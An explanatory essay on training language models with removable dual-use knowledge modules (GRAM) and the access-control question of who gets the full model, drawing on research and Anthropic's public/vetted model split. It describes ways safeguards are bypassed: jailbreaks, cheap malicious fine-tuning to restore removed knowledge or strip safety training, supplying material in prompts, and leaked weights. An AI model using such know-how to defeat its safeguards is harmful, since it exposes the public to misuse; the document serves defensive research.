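# Who should get the full-capability model when dangerous modules are switched off for the public

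## What does it mean to switch off a module for the public?

Access control is a long-established practice in computer security that lets each user reach only the resources they have permission to use. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) propose applying it to the knowledge inside an AI model. They focus on dual-use capabilities, which serve both beneficial and harmful ends, such as finding flaws in software or working with viruses. They train a language model so that its knowledge of each such field gathers in a removable module. A developer could then delete the virology module from the public version and keep it in a version for vetted customers, whose identity, needs and security the developer has checked.

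Suppose a vaccine laboratory and an anonymous user both ask a model how to grow a dangerous virus in quantity, in the same words. The laboratory has good reason to ask. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, which require scientists to grow the pathogen they want to prevent. Similarly, the developers of the blood-pressure drug captopril had to isolate the toxic components of snake venom. The anonymous user could be a biologist working from home or somebody who wants a weapon. The right answer depends on who is asking, and the wording of the question isn't enough to tell. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, warns that sophisticated actors know how to make a dangerous task look like ordinary research.

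A developer that cannot tell the two apart has to help both or turn both away. Roland and colleagues call this the dual-use dilemma.

### Hosted models and downloaded ones

Training a language model produces a long list of numbers, called weights, and everything the model can do depends on them. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and alter it. Users of Claude send requests to servers that Anthropic or one of its cloud partners controls and receive text back, but they don't get a copy of the weights. This arrangement is called hosted access. It lets the provider choose which version of the model answers, screen inputs and outputs, and end the service at any time.

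The provider loses control of all of that once people can download the model's weights. Anyone can then remove the model's safety guardrails, as AE Studio, which developed the module method with Anthropic, explains in its newsletter *GRAM momentum edition*. A module switch has the same weakness, so it works only if the developer keeps the full weights private or deletes the module before releasing any weights. Roland and colleagues suggest using their method to delete modules in this way.

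Hosted access also comes in degrees. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest behaviour occurs when a user can address a model directly. Anthropic's product Claude Security therefore runs one of the company's most restricted models in the background. The customer submits code and receives a list of vulnerabilities with suggested patches, but cannot ask the model for an attack. This works because a patch is fairly safe to hand to anyone. It is harder to think of an equivalent for the vaccine laboratory, because the laboratory wants the growing instructions themselves.

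### Blocking an answer and removing the knowledge

Today's safeguards mostly block answers. Refusal training teaches the model to decline harmful requests. A classifier is a separate program that screens requests and answers and blocks those it flags as dangerous.

Claude Fable, the most capable model that Anthropic offers to the general public, relies heavily on classifiers. Anthropic writes rules about what to allow and what to stop, develops training data from them, and trains a smaller AI system to tell the two apart. When this classifier flags a biology request, the system passes the request to a weaker Claude model and tells the user so, which Anthropic calls a fallback. At the launch in June 2026, Anthropic blocked almost all biology requests this way, including harmless ones, and accepted the false alarms so that it could release the model early. An update in August cut biology-related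 fallbacks by about 85% in the company's testing. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, which Anthropic said left Fable unusable for professional biology research. The vaccine laboratory and the anonymous user would both have received the weaker model's answer.

Blocking leaves all the dangerous knowledge in the weights, and an attacker who finds a jailbreak, a way of wording a request that gets past the safeguards, can reach it, as Anthropic acknowledges in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*. Before Fable's launch, Anthropic ran a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for the flaws they find. More than 1,000 hours of testing turned up no universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across many different requests. However, the UK government's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first round of tests. Anthropic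 thinks it is probably impossible to rule out universal jailbreaks altogether, and aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale. Anthropic is reporting on its own defences, though its inclusion of the British result makes its account easier to believe.

Switching off a module, or ablating it, means deleting its weights or leaving them out of the computation, so that the model can't use the knowledge in them. A jailbreak against the public version would then yield only what the rest of the model can work out. In experiments by Roland and colleagues, a model with a module ablated performed much like a model that had never trained on that module's material.

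Anthropic acknowledges that some dual-use capabilities could be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them. Virology is an obvious candidate because it shares so much with the rest of biology.

Removing a module is also less precise than using classifiers. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the classifiers on that model, the September 2026 version, let anyone search source code for vulnerabilities but redirect requests to write an exploit, a program that attacks through such a flaw. A single cybersecurity module would be either on or off for both tasks. Separate modules might solve this, but only if the developer could sort the training data that finely. More fundamentally, classifiers assess each question, so an anonymous student's harmless question can get through, whereas a module is switched on or off for each customer. A customer without the virology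 module gets the same poor answers to advanced questions, whether they are harmless or dangerous.

### The proposal and the question it leaves open

The developer trains one model in a single run, with a module for each dual-use domain. Every module is off by default, and the public gets this version. The developer turns modules on for customers it trusts.

A developer need not turn on every module for a given customer. The set of domains that are active for a customer is that customer's capability profile. A vaccine laboratory's profile would include virology but have no reason to include nuclear physics. Roland and colleagues connect this to the principle of least privilege, a computer security rule that gives people only the permissions their task requires. Four modules, each on or off, give 2⁴ = 16 possible profiles. A developer could in theory get the same result by training 16 models,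 each with a different combination of topics filtered out of its data. But according to Anthropic, even a second training run would cost too much for the largest models, so individual profiles are feasible only because one training run can provide all of them.

The technique does not help decide whom to trust. Roland and colleagues refer to trusted deployments with a legitimate need but do not say how to establish either the trust or the need, and they leave the connection with organisational and policy safeguards to future work. Anthropic's example of a suitable customer, a vetted biosecurity lab, assumes that the vetting has already been done.

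Also, the most trusted applicants may not be the ones who most need the full model. A famous university department may have a spotless record and no use for advanced virology, while a three-person start-up may need it badly but have little proof of good character. Someone has to rule on such cases, and it is not obvious that this should be the company that sells the model, which gains revenue from each admission and takes the blame for a bad one. A government could decide instead, or a body independent of both. Whoever decides will wrongly refuse some applicants, which deprives laboratories of a research tool, and wrongly admit others, which could harm people who have never heard of the model.

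### What exists today

No commercial model is known to have removable modules. Anthropic has not applied the method, which its developers call GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), to any of its production models and says it is not sure it ever will. The largest model in the experiments had 5 billion parameters, or individual weights. Roland and colleagues do not know whether their results hold at the scale of leading commercial models, or what happens to the modules during the later training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. They add that developers may prefer to avoid the extra complexity. AE Studio reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since pointed to the research as one promising way to make downloadable models safer.

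The nearest commercial counterpart is Anthropic's split between Claude Fable, for the public, and Claude Mythos, for vetted customers. In April 2026 the company released a first Mythos model to a small group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software. On 9 June it launched Fable 5 for everyone and Mythos 5 for the restricted group, and Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that the underlying model was the same. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 versions describes two configurations "sharing identical model weights". Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), dated 9 November, also calls them the same underlying model and attributes Fable's general release to its safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. The two models cost the same, but organisations that want Mythos apply through a verification programme,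 one for cybersecurity and one for biology.

A Mythos customer thus gets a less restricted version of the public model, not an unrestricted one. The System Card describes Mythos 5.1 as having no safeguards where it explains which version the testers used, but as having more permissive safeguards elsewhere. The second description fits what customers receive, since a life scientist in the programme works under safeguards adapted to professional research, while Anthropic keeps all the other safeguards in place.

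Anthropic's split already looks something like a capability profile. In a post accompanying their paper, Roland and colleagues criticise today's tiered access as coarse, because a user gets either every capability the model has or a weaker model across the board. This criticism fits Anthropic's split only loosely. According to its launch announcement, the company planned from the start to lift the cyber safeguards for one group and the biology safeguards for another. However, it enforces the split with classifiers, and everyone uses the same weights, which contain all of the model's knowledge.

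The split is therefore useful evidence about vetting. A provider with removable modules would have to make the same decisions about the same applicants, including impostors with good paperwork and honest laboratories without any, so experience from admitting Mythos customers should carry over.

The split also gives a rough idea of how much the public would notice a missing module. In Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback, and in those sessions Fable performed effectively as well as Mythos. It seems most people would not miss a virology module. But the figure probably understates how much people would notice, because it counts sessions, and a biologist who finds that Fable won't help with her work has little reason to start another.

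The split between Fable and Mythos offers no evidence on whether removal works, since Anthropic has removed nothing. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding tasks, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%, but this gap doesn't measure the effect of removing dangerous knowledge. When the safeguards intervened on that test, a weaker Claude model completed the task in Fable's place, as Anthropic explains in a note to the results. The gap therefore depends on how often the classifiers fired and how much worse the substitute was. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* again attributes the difference to the safeguards. A model with a module ablated would not need a substitute, because it would go on answering with part of its weights missing, and neither pair of scores indicates how well it would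 do.

The two designs also differ in how someone could get around them. Someone who wants the knowledge that Fable withholds can pose as a legitimate applicant for Mythos or try to jailbreak Fable. On a hosted model with the module ablated, jailbreaking would fail to the extent that the removal was clean. An attacker could still pose as a legitimate applicant or steal the full weights from the provider's servers. A wrongly admitted customer would do no more harm than today, but wrong admissions would make up a larger share of the remaining risk.

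## How can one trained model serve both a public and a full version?

Ordinary training doesn't produce separate modules that a developer could switch off. A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. After each batch of text, the training program adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. A virology paper changes the same weights as a recipe or a court ruling, so after training nobody can identify which weights hold the knowledge of virology.

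Gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), a method that Roland and colleagues published in July 2026, controls which weights learn from which texts. For each batch of texts, the training program computes a gradient, which is a list of adjustments to the weights. Routing the gradient means applying those adjustments to some weights and not others.

### How a module fills with knowledge

A transformer, the standard design for language models, passes text through a stack of layers, and each layer contains a block called a multilayer perceptron. Roland and colleagues keep that block as the core of the layer and add smaller blocks beside it, one for each dual-use domain. The virology module consists of the virology blocks in all the layers together. The layer adds up the outputs of whichever blocks are on:

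h_out = m₁E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m_N E_N(h_in)

Here h_in is the list of numbers entering the layer, E₁ is the core, and E₂ to E_N are the modules. Each m is 1 if its block is on and 0 if it is off, and m₁ is always 1. With four modules, N is 5. To serve a laboratory that needs only virology, the provider sets m to 1 for the virology module and to 0 for the other three modules.

During training, the label on each batch of text decides which blocks take part and which ones learn:

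- On general text, the core makes the prediction and learns from it. On a fraction of these batches, the program also turns on one module at random and lets it learn too.
- On virology text, the core and the virology module predict together. The module always learns from the batch, the core learns only some of the time, and the other modules stay off.

The virology module can use the core's knowledge of grammar and general science, so it doesn't have to learn English from virology papers. This matters a great deal when specialised text is scarce. DEMix, an older design that gives each domain its own block but has no shared core, performed very badly in the same tests because each block had to learn the basics of language separately.

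Training depends on two probabilities. Auxiliary spread is the chance that the core learns from a dual-use batch, and core robustness is the chance that a random module takes part in a general batch. Anthropic's plain-language account describes the general weights as frozen whenever the model trains on dual-use text, which is what happens at a spread of zero. But Roland and colleagues set the spread to 0.5 in their main experiment, so the core, which is all that remains in the public version, learned directly from about half of the virology batches.

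### Two earlier methods

GRAM grew out of gradient routing, a general way to control where a network learns, which Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues introduced in *Gradient Routing* (2024). In one test, they took a model with 0.7 billion parameters and directed what it learned from 20 virology-related tokens, such as "virus", "genome" and "vaccine", to a small group of neurons. Deleting those neurons raised the model's error on ordinary web text even more than on virology text. After they briefly trained the model on web text to repair the damage and retrained it on two virology documents, its error on virology remained 0.182 above its starting point, against 0.032 for web text. The virology knowledge had gathered roughly where they wanted it, but the rest of the network had apparently come to depend on the deleted neurons.

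Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, dealt with this dependence by switching off the removable weights whenever the model trained on text labelled as general. Their method, selective gradient masking, also stops labelled dual-use text from changing the other weights. They used it to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia, with a penalty equivalent to about 5% of the training computation. GRAM extends the idea to several modules in one model and lets the developer choose how strictly to separate them.

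### Reading the compute ratio

Roland and colleagues judge a model by its loss, a measure of prediction error that falls as the model gives more probability to the tokens that actually come next. Equal differences in loss can mean very different things in different domains, so they convert each loss into a compute ratio. They train an ordinary model, the baseline, on all the data and record its loss on each domain as training proceeds. The compute ratio of another model is then:

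baseline training steps needed to reach that model's loss ÷ baseline training steps needed to reach the baseline's own final loss

The number of steps comes from fitting the curve L(s) = A(s + s₀)^(−α) to the baseline's record, where L is the loss and s is the number of steps, and then solving for the s at which the baseline's loss equals the GRAM model's. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the baseline trains for 10,000 steps, s₀ is 0 and α is 0.1. With its virology module off, a GRAM model has a loss on virology text 5% above the baseline's final loss. The baseline passed that level at about step 6,100, because (1/1.05)¹⁰ is roughly 0.61, so the compute ratio is 0.61.

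A ratio of 0.61 should be compared with the ratio for a model that never trained on virology, which developers produce by filtering virology out of the training data. Even that model scores far above zero, which Roland and colleagues name as the ideal for a removed domain, because most of a virology paper is ordinary scientific English that a model can predict without any virology. For the same reason, a ratio of 0.61 doesn't mean that 61% of the virology remains.

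The ratio also shows how the two probabilities trade general performance against removal. In a series of runs on children's stories, raising the auxiliary spread from 0 to 1 improved the ratio from 0.90 to 0.97 on the core and from 0.88 to 1.04 on the retained topics. It also raised the ratio on the removed topics from 0.69 to 0.89, so removal was weaker.

Core robustness affects who gets the better general model. When it was set to zero, the core scored 0.98 with every module off and 0.87 with one module on, because the modules had never worked on general text. The public would have had a better general model than the approved customers. At middle values, the core scored about 0.93 both with every module off and with one on. At 1, the core depended on the modules, and deleting them all cut its score to 0.79. Roland and colleagues recommend 0.3 to 0.5 for the spread and 0.2 to 0.5 for robustness.

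### From children's stories to virology

The first main experiment used two million machine-written children's stories, sorted into 48 topics. Four topics, including alien encounters and stories with a deadline, each got a module in a model with 26 million parameters. The other 44 formed the general data. Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with data filtering and with two cheaper methods:

- LoRA trains a model on general text only, freezes it, and then trains a small add-on for each domain.
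- MaxEnt is a form of unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a finished model. It retrains a model that has learned everything until its predictions on the unwanted text are as uncertain as possible.

| Method | General stories | Retained topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after malicious fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
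| LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM nearly matched filtering in every column, and filtering needed five separate training runs. LoRA seems to remove topics more strongly, but its model was also worse at general stories. In one sample, a boy called Samuel wakes before dawn to a strange whirring outside. The GRAM model continued the story with a small glowing alien when the alien module was on, and with tiny robots working in the fields when it was off. When the researchers raised the number of removable topics from 4 to 20, removal weakened somewhat, but the general score hardly changed.

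The second experiment used real dual-use text and a model with 800 million parameters. The general data contained 16 billion tokens of web pages, computer code and scientific papers. Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp (a stand-in for specialised code) had about 40 million tokens each, or 0.25% of the total. Each module had 49.2 million weights. Roland and colleagues put general scientific papers in the core data so that a module could not look useful just because it had learned how papers are laid out.

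GRAM and LoRA both roughly matched filtering on general text, retained domains and removed domains, using a fifth of the computation. With its module on, GRAM reached about 0.98 of the baseline on virology. In a few sample sentences, turning the virology module off raised the error on words such as "latency" and "viral" but barely affected the grammar around them. Roland and colleagues chose these sentences as illustrations, so the sentences are weaker evidence than the averages.

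The third experiment repeated the comparison at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, with more training text for larger models. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size. With the virology module off, larger models fell further behind the baseline of their own size. The researchers suspect that small models learn little beyond general language from any text, so they have little virology knowledge to lose.

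The evidence is weakest for the largest models, because the researchers trained only one model of each kind at 2 and 5 billion parameters. The 5-billion model also did unexpectedly well on retained virology. Roland and colleagues attribute this to changing how they accumulated gradients at that size without balancing the change with their other settings. They mark their guess at the proper value with a dotted line.

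### Retraining and missing labels

Malicious fine-tuning means further training on harmful text to restore a removed capability. To simulate it, Roland and colleagues trained each 800-million-parameter model on 512 extracts (about half a million tokens) from the removed domain and kept the best result from up to 200 passes over them. GRAM and LoRA resisted about as well as filtering. The MaxEnt models recovered most of the lost capability, which suggests that MaxEnt had hidden the knowledge rather than removed it.

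Half a million tokens is only about 1.3% of the domain's training text. The researchers describe an attacker with that much data as limited, and expect more data to bring back some of the knowledge, even in a filtered model. Shilov and colleagues kept training until the model's knowledge of the removed biology matched an unfiltered model's. That took 92 million tokens after either selective gradient masking or their strictest filter, and 13 million after a popular unlearning method. Selective gradient masking therefore forces an attacker to teach the model the subject again almost from the start, which is expensive but possible for someone who has the weights.

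The small amount of retraining data also complicates the finding that larger models resist retraining better. The attacker got half a million tokens at every model size, while the original training data grew with the model. Those tokens equaled about a fifth of the virology text used to train the smallest model, but only about 0.2% of the virology text used to train the largest. Some of the larger models' added resistance probably comes from the attacker having less data relative to the original training text.

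In all these tests, every text carried the right label, which no developer can expect of text from the web. Roland and colleagues deleted half the labels and trained models with 400 million parameters. Filtering and LoRA had to treat unlabelled text as general, while GRAM turned on every module for it and trained them all. On the removed domains, where a lower score means better removal, GRAM scored 0.60 and both filtering and LoRA scored 0.85. GRAM's general score was slightly lower than filtering's, at 0.96 against 0.99.

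Surprisingly, training on unlabelled virology papers can leave the public version with less knowledge of virology than trying to discard them. Cloud and colleagues attribute this to what they call absorption. The labelled papers make the virology module good at predicting virology. The module then already predicts much of each unlabelled paper correctly, which leaves less error for the core to learn from, so the new knowledge collects mostly in the module.

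To measure how much knowledge leaks into the general weights, Shilov and colleagues trained a small model on English and Spanish stories and left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. The general weights picked up only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount.

This is GRAM's clearest advantage over filtering, but the test was easier than real labelling in one respect, because the labels were missing at random. A real labelling program would probably miss the unusual cases, such as a dangerous protocol in the appendix of a veterinary thesis. Roland and colleagues list errors of this kind among their open questions.

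### Four modules, sixteen profiles

The number of capability profiles is 2^(N−1), where N counts the core as well as the modules, so each added module doubles the number of profiles. Four modules give sixteen profiles. One has every module off, four have one module on, six have two on, four have three on, and one has all four on.

Having sixteen possible profiles is only useful if the modules work together. Roland and colleagues turned on all four modules at once, a combination the model had never met in training, and found that virology performance held steady. When they did the same with LoRA's add-ons, performance fell in every domain. Their main comparisons cover six of the sixteen profiles: no modules, each module alone, and all four. Pairs and triples will probably work, since they fall between the tested cases, but the main comparisons leave them out, and a vaccine laboratory that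 also runs its own computer security would need one of these combinations.

A module can also be partly on. When the researchers multiplied a module's output by values between 0 and 1, its capability rose smoothly with the multiplier while general performance stayed flat. A provider could in principle sell a model with partial virology capability, although it is hard to say what that would be useful for.

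The forum essay *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* extends the count to sixteen categories of sensitive knowledge, which give 65,536 profiles. The categories include manipulation techniques and how developers test their AI systems. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, make individual sources removable. They give each source its own pattern of neurons from a shared pool, and leaving that pattern out removes what the model learned from the source.

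A developer with one filtered model decides once, for all users, whether it should include virology. With GRAM, which makes separate profiles easy to produce, that decision only sets the default, and each customer can ask for an exception. A thousand customers and four modules make 4,000 yes-or-no decisions. The work grows more slowly than the number of possible profiles, because a reviewer can consider each domain separately. But some combinations may deserve their own review, because a customer with access to both the nuclear physics and cybersecurity modules is better placed to attack a power station than two customers with access to one each.

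Cost used to settle most requests for a full-capability model. A developer that couldn't afford to train a second model had a good reason to refuse a vaccine laboratory, even if it trusted the laboratory. Once a model has a virology module, turning it on costs very little, so a refusal reflects the developer's judgement about the customer or the risk.

The developer also chooses how finely to label the training data before any customer applies. If all of virology shares one label, nobody can later give a customer access to methods for growing vaccine strains while withholding methods for making a virus more transmissible.

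### How clean is the removal?

Virology is entangled with the rest of biology, so removing a model's knowledge of virology may unavoidably harm its knowledge of the rest. Cloud and colleagues claim only that gradient routing might offer a better trade-off, not that it avoids this problem.

The GRAM experiments can hardly detect such harm. The general score averages over web pages, code and scientific papers of all kinds, so a loss confined to ordinary immunology or medicine would barely move it. A newer method gives a better view. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, worked with three finished models of up to 35 billion parameters. These are mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer holds many small blocks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Jin and colleagues proceeded in five steps:

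1. They copied the experts that hazardous text used most, compared with general text.
2. They trained the copies on hazardous text and the originals on general text, and taught the router to send hazardous text to the copies.
3. They took the copies out and used an unlearning method to clean up what remained.
4. They put the copies back and gave the whole model instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests.
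5. They deleted the copies to make the public version and kept them in the version for authorised users.

They tested both versions with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. On Qwen3.5, the 35-billion-parameter model, the full version answered 81.7% of the biology questions correctly and the public version 42.8%. Guessing would give 25%. The public version of another model, Intern-S2, scored higher, at 55.0%. Both the deletion and the unlearning step contributed to the gap. Before any cleaning up or instruction tuning, deleting the copied experts left Qwen3.5 at 62.9%, compared with 83.2% for the original model.

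The damage to general knowledge was small on average but very uneven. Jin and colleagues measured it with MMLU, a broad exam covering school and university subjects. Ten biology and health subjects made up 15% of the questions but accounted for 57–75% of the lost marks. On those subjects, the public version of Intern-S2 scored 68.2% before instruction tuning, while a version that had gone through the unlearning step alone scored 85.8%. The two were within a point of each other on everything else, so a nursing student would notice the difference but most users would not.

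Removing cybersecurity knowledge had fewer side effects. Deleting its experts lowered MMLU scores by less than one point in all three models. The one strange exception was Gemma 4 before instruction tuning, which lost 9.5 points on the cybersecurity questions and 9.5 on school arithmetic. Instruction tuning closed most of the arithmetic gap.

These results don't carry over directly to GRAM, which separates domains from the start of training and so has less to separate later. Shilov and colleagues also separate domains from the start, and their results on neighbouring subjects are more encouraging. Their model learned more medicine, chemistry and environmental science than a model trained without any of those subjects, but still ended up with less knowledge of biology than a model trained without the articles labelled as biology.

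Jin and colleagues show that a switch of this general kind can survive instruction tuning, which nobody has tried with GRAM. They made the task easier by leaving life-science material out of the tuning data. After the same tuning, the full versions for authorised users scored 2.3 to 6.0 points lower on WMDP than the original models did.

Roland and colleagues tested their GRAM models only on how well they predict text, so a model that predicts virology papers badly might still give useful help with a virology task. Prediction loss usually tracks task performance, but the dangerous cases are those where it doesn't. Shilov and colleagues face the same problem because their models were too small to get meaningful scores on tests such as WMDP.

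The compute ratio also doesn't measure how capable the public version is in absolute terms. It compares each model with a baseline of the same size, and that baseline improves as models grow. Roland and colleagues note that their larger models are still better in absolute terms at the removed domains than their smaller ones. This matters for a public release because an attacker can use whatever help the public version gives, however far it trails the full one. If the trend continues, the public version of a large enough model could be better at virology than the full version of an older model that its developer thought too dangerous to release. Nobody has tested GRAM at a scale where this could happen.

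A capable model might also regain the missing knowledge during a conversation. Shilov and colleagues expect their method to be vulnerable to users who paste dangerous material into the prompt, as filtered models are. When a reader raised this problem under Roland and colleagues' post on the forum LessWrong, someone argued in reply that removal still helps because the attacker has to find and supply the material, and the provider of a hosted model can watch for it. The reply was deliberately limited to material that users supply. It didn't cover the harder case of a model that works out the missing virology from the general biology it still has, which becomes more plausible as models get better at research.

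A provider using such a switch can therefore promise only that the private modules won't run for a user without permission, as long as nobody has compromised the system that controls access. It can't promise that the public version has no virology, because the switch doesn't remove capabilities already present in the shared weights. The switch also doesn't stop an authorised user from copying the answers to somebody else. *Policy-Masked Private Experts* (2026) sets out these limits for a similar switch in mixture-of-experts models.

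## Why does switching off a module fail once the full weights are downloaded?

The weights don't contain the switch that turns a module on or off. In GRAM the switch is the list of ones and zeros, m, that multiplies each block's output, and whoever runs the model supplies that list. The provider does this on its own server, but anyone who downloads the weights can do it on their own copy. A developer could ship the weights with a program that always sets the virology module to 0, but the same weights would run just as well under another program that sets it to 1.

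Everything therefore depends on who has which weights. There are four situations to keep apart:

| Situation | Who controls the switch | What an attacker still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| The provider hosts everything | The provider | Get past the provider's access checks, or steal the weights |
| The public has the core, and the developer deleted the modules from it | Nobody, because there is nothing to switch on | Teach the model the subject again, or supply the knowledge in the prompt |
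| The full weights get out | Anyone with a copy | Change a setting |
| The public has the core, and one module leaks | Anyone with both files | Get hold of the module |

Today's commercial models have no known modules that could be kept separate from the rest. Anyone who stole a hosted model's weights would get all of its dangerous knowledge, without the classifiers that guard it.

### The provider hosts everything

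Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, point out that a provider hosting a model can screen requests, limit their number, investigate abuse, update the safeguards, revoke a single customer's access and withdraw the model. It can do this because every request runs on its own machine, which checks the customer's permissions first. The provider can cut off a customer without their cooperation by changing its own records, so that the customer's next request fails.

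An attacker who wants the virology module has to defeat that check by deceiving the provider's vetting, misusing an approved account, breaking into the system that stores the permissions, or finding an employee who will change them.

Some providers also let customers fine-tune a hosted model, and researchers have used such a service to remove a closed model's safety training. Toh and Jain note that a provider can detect this kind of attack and revoke the fine-tuned model, because it never leaves the provider's servers.

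Modules would also let a provider keep the dangerous weights off most of its servers. The public version needs only the core, so the provider could store the module files on a few machines with tighter security. With an ordinary model, every server that answers the public also holds the virology knowledge. Separating the files this way would make GRAM less convenient, since part of its appeal is that a single deployment can serve every customer. Any cloud company that runs the model for the provider would have to take the same precaution.

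### Only the ablated weights are public

Toh and Jain mention good reasons to publish a model: private use on one's own machines, adaptation to neglected languages, independent auditing and less dependence on a handful of companies. If the developer deletes the dual-use modules before publishing the model, a user could still set m to 1 for virology, but there would be no virology block for it to multiply.

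An attacker would have to put the knowledge back. GRAM's own fine-tuning test simulated only a small attack, so models trained on filtered data provide better evidence. Ablated GRAM models closely resemble them.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. For the filtered models, they first removed text about dual-use biology. The strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious terms, which was 8–9% of the documents. A milder version sent some of the flagged documents to a classifier for a second check. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training. The filtered models matched the unfiltered one on general tests but scored no better than chance on a fill-in version of the WMDP biology questions.

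The researchers then attacked their own models with up to 10,000 steps of malicious fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of biology text, roughly 600 times as much as Roland and colleagues used. The filtered models resisted this better than models with any other defence in the study. Methods that developers apply after training failed more than ten times sooner. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia articles undid those methods but didn't restore the biology knowledge missing from the filtered models.

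Supplying the knowledge in the prompt worked much better. O'Brien and colleagues produced 1,000 questions from the abstracts of research papers and tested the models on them with and without the abstract. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract, because they could still read and reason about text on a subject they had not been trained on. Circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a model's internal processing when a dangerous subject comes up, largely prevented this. But no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. When users run the model on their own computers, the provider also cannot monitor whether they paste in such material.

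O'Brien and colleagues think 300 million tokens is not a lot in absolute terms, since anyone who can manage 100 steps of fine-tuning can probably manage several thousand. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, put the computing cost of one such run at about $50, assuming the attacker already has suitable text and knows how to fine-tune a model. O'Brien and colleagues expect getting the text to be the harder part. The WMDP questions and datasets cost more than $200,000 to make, and they cover only a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

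Most of the protection therefore depends on good training material being scarce, which it isn't for some subjects. Maiwald and colleagues studied models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. They trained models of up to 3 billion parameters without viral proteins, then measured how much retraining it took to restore the lost performance. Larger models needed more computing, but a model with 650 million parameters needed only about $15 worth, and even the largest needed less than $80 worth. Most of the relevant sequences are public, so an attacker would have little else to pay for.

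These figures measure how well a model predicts properties of viral proteins, which is very different from the ability to cause harm. The researchers also trained each model only once. Still, they conclude that filtering alone is not a robust safeguard and that developers may also need to control access to the models or the data. A virology module would probably fall between the two studies. Roland and colleagues' module learned from published papers, which are easy to find, but the most dangerous practical knowledge may not be in them.

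Two other recent results point in opposite directions:

- Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went beyond filtering. During the original training, they repeatedly pushed the model to predict medical text worse. At 1 billion parameters, an attacker then needed over 20 times as much medical text to reach an unfiltered model's performance as after filtering alone. If the same factor applied to the $50 run, it would cost over $1,000, which is still affordable for a determined group. The stronger the suppression, the more it can cost in performance elsewhere, though this trade-off improved with model size.
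- Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, reported that the advantage of O'Brien and colleagues' filtered model could vanish or even reverse under different attack conditions, although they tested this in only a few short runs.

Deleting a module before publication is worth doing, because restoring the capability then takes data, skill and some money instead of a change of setting. But the developer can't predict how much work restoring it will take, and can't add a stronger defence to copies of the core that people have already downloaded.

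### The full weights get out

The developer may publish the complete model or install it under licence on a customer's own servers. A customer or employee may pass it on, or a thief may copy it. In every case, whoever has the copy controls the switch. Turning on the virology module takes no training data and very little expertise. It has to be this easy because approved customers depend on the same switch.

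On a downloaded copy, a module switch is an even weaker obstacle than refusal training, which takes some work to remove. Toh and Jain cite an experiment that undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model for less than $200. A developer could combine the two, but refusal training would then be the only real barrier, and it is cheap to remove.

Licensed installation is perhaps the easiest case to misjudge, because the provider knows the customer and has a signed contract. A hospital group might want the model on its own servers so that patient records never leave the building. Even if its contract allowed the virology module and forbade the nuclear physics one, the hospital's administrators could turn on either without the provider seeing it.

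Two well-known leaks followed releases to selected recipients. In February 2023, Meta offered its language model LLaMA for download to researchers it approved case by case. CyberScoop reported that a link to the model appeared on the message board 4chan the following month and that copies spread quickly by torrent, a way of sharing files directly between users' computers.

In June 2023, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led the US Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law, wrote to Meta. They put "leak" in quotation marks because they thought Meta should have expected the model to spread. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, by what criteria, and whether it had considered letting researchers use the model on Meta's own systems instead.

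The second leak involved Mistral, a French developer. In late January 2024, an anonymous user posted a model called "miqu-1-70b" on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. It performed so well that people guessed it came from Mistral, and some suspected the company of leaking it on purpose. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, then said that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked it, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model nearing GPT-4* and The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*. Mistral had trained this older model on top of Meta's Llama 2 and given it to a few customers. The leaked copy was quantised, or compressed by storing each weight less precisely.

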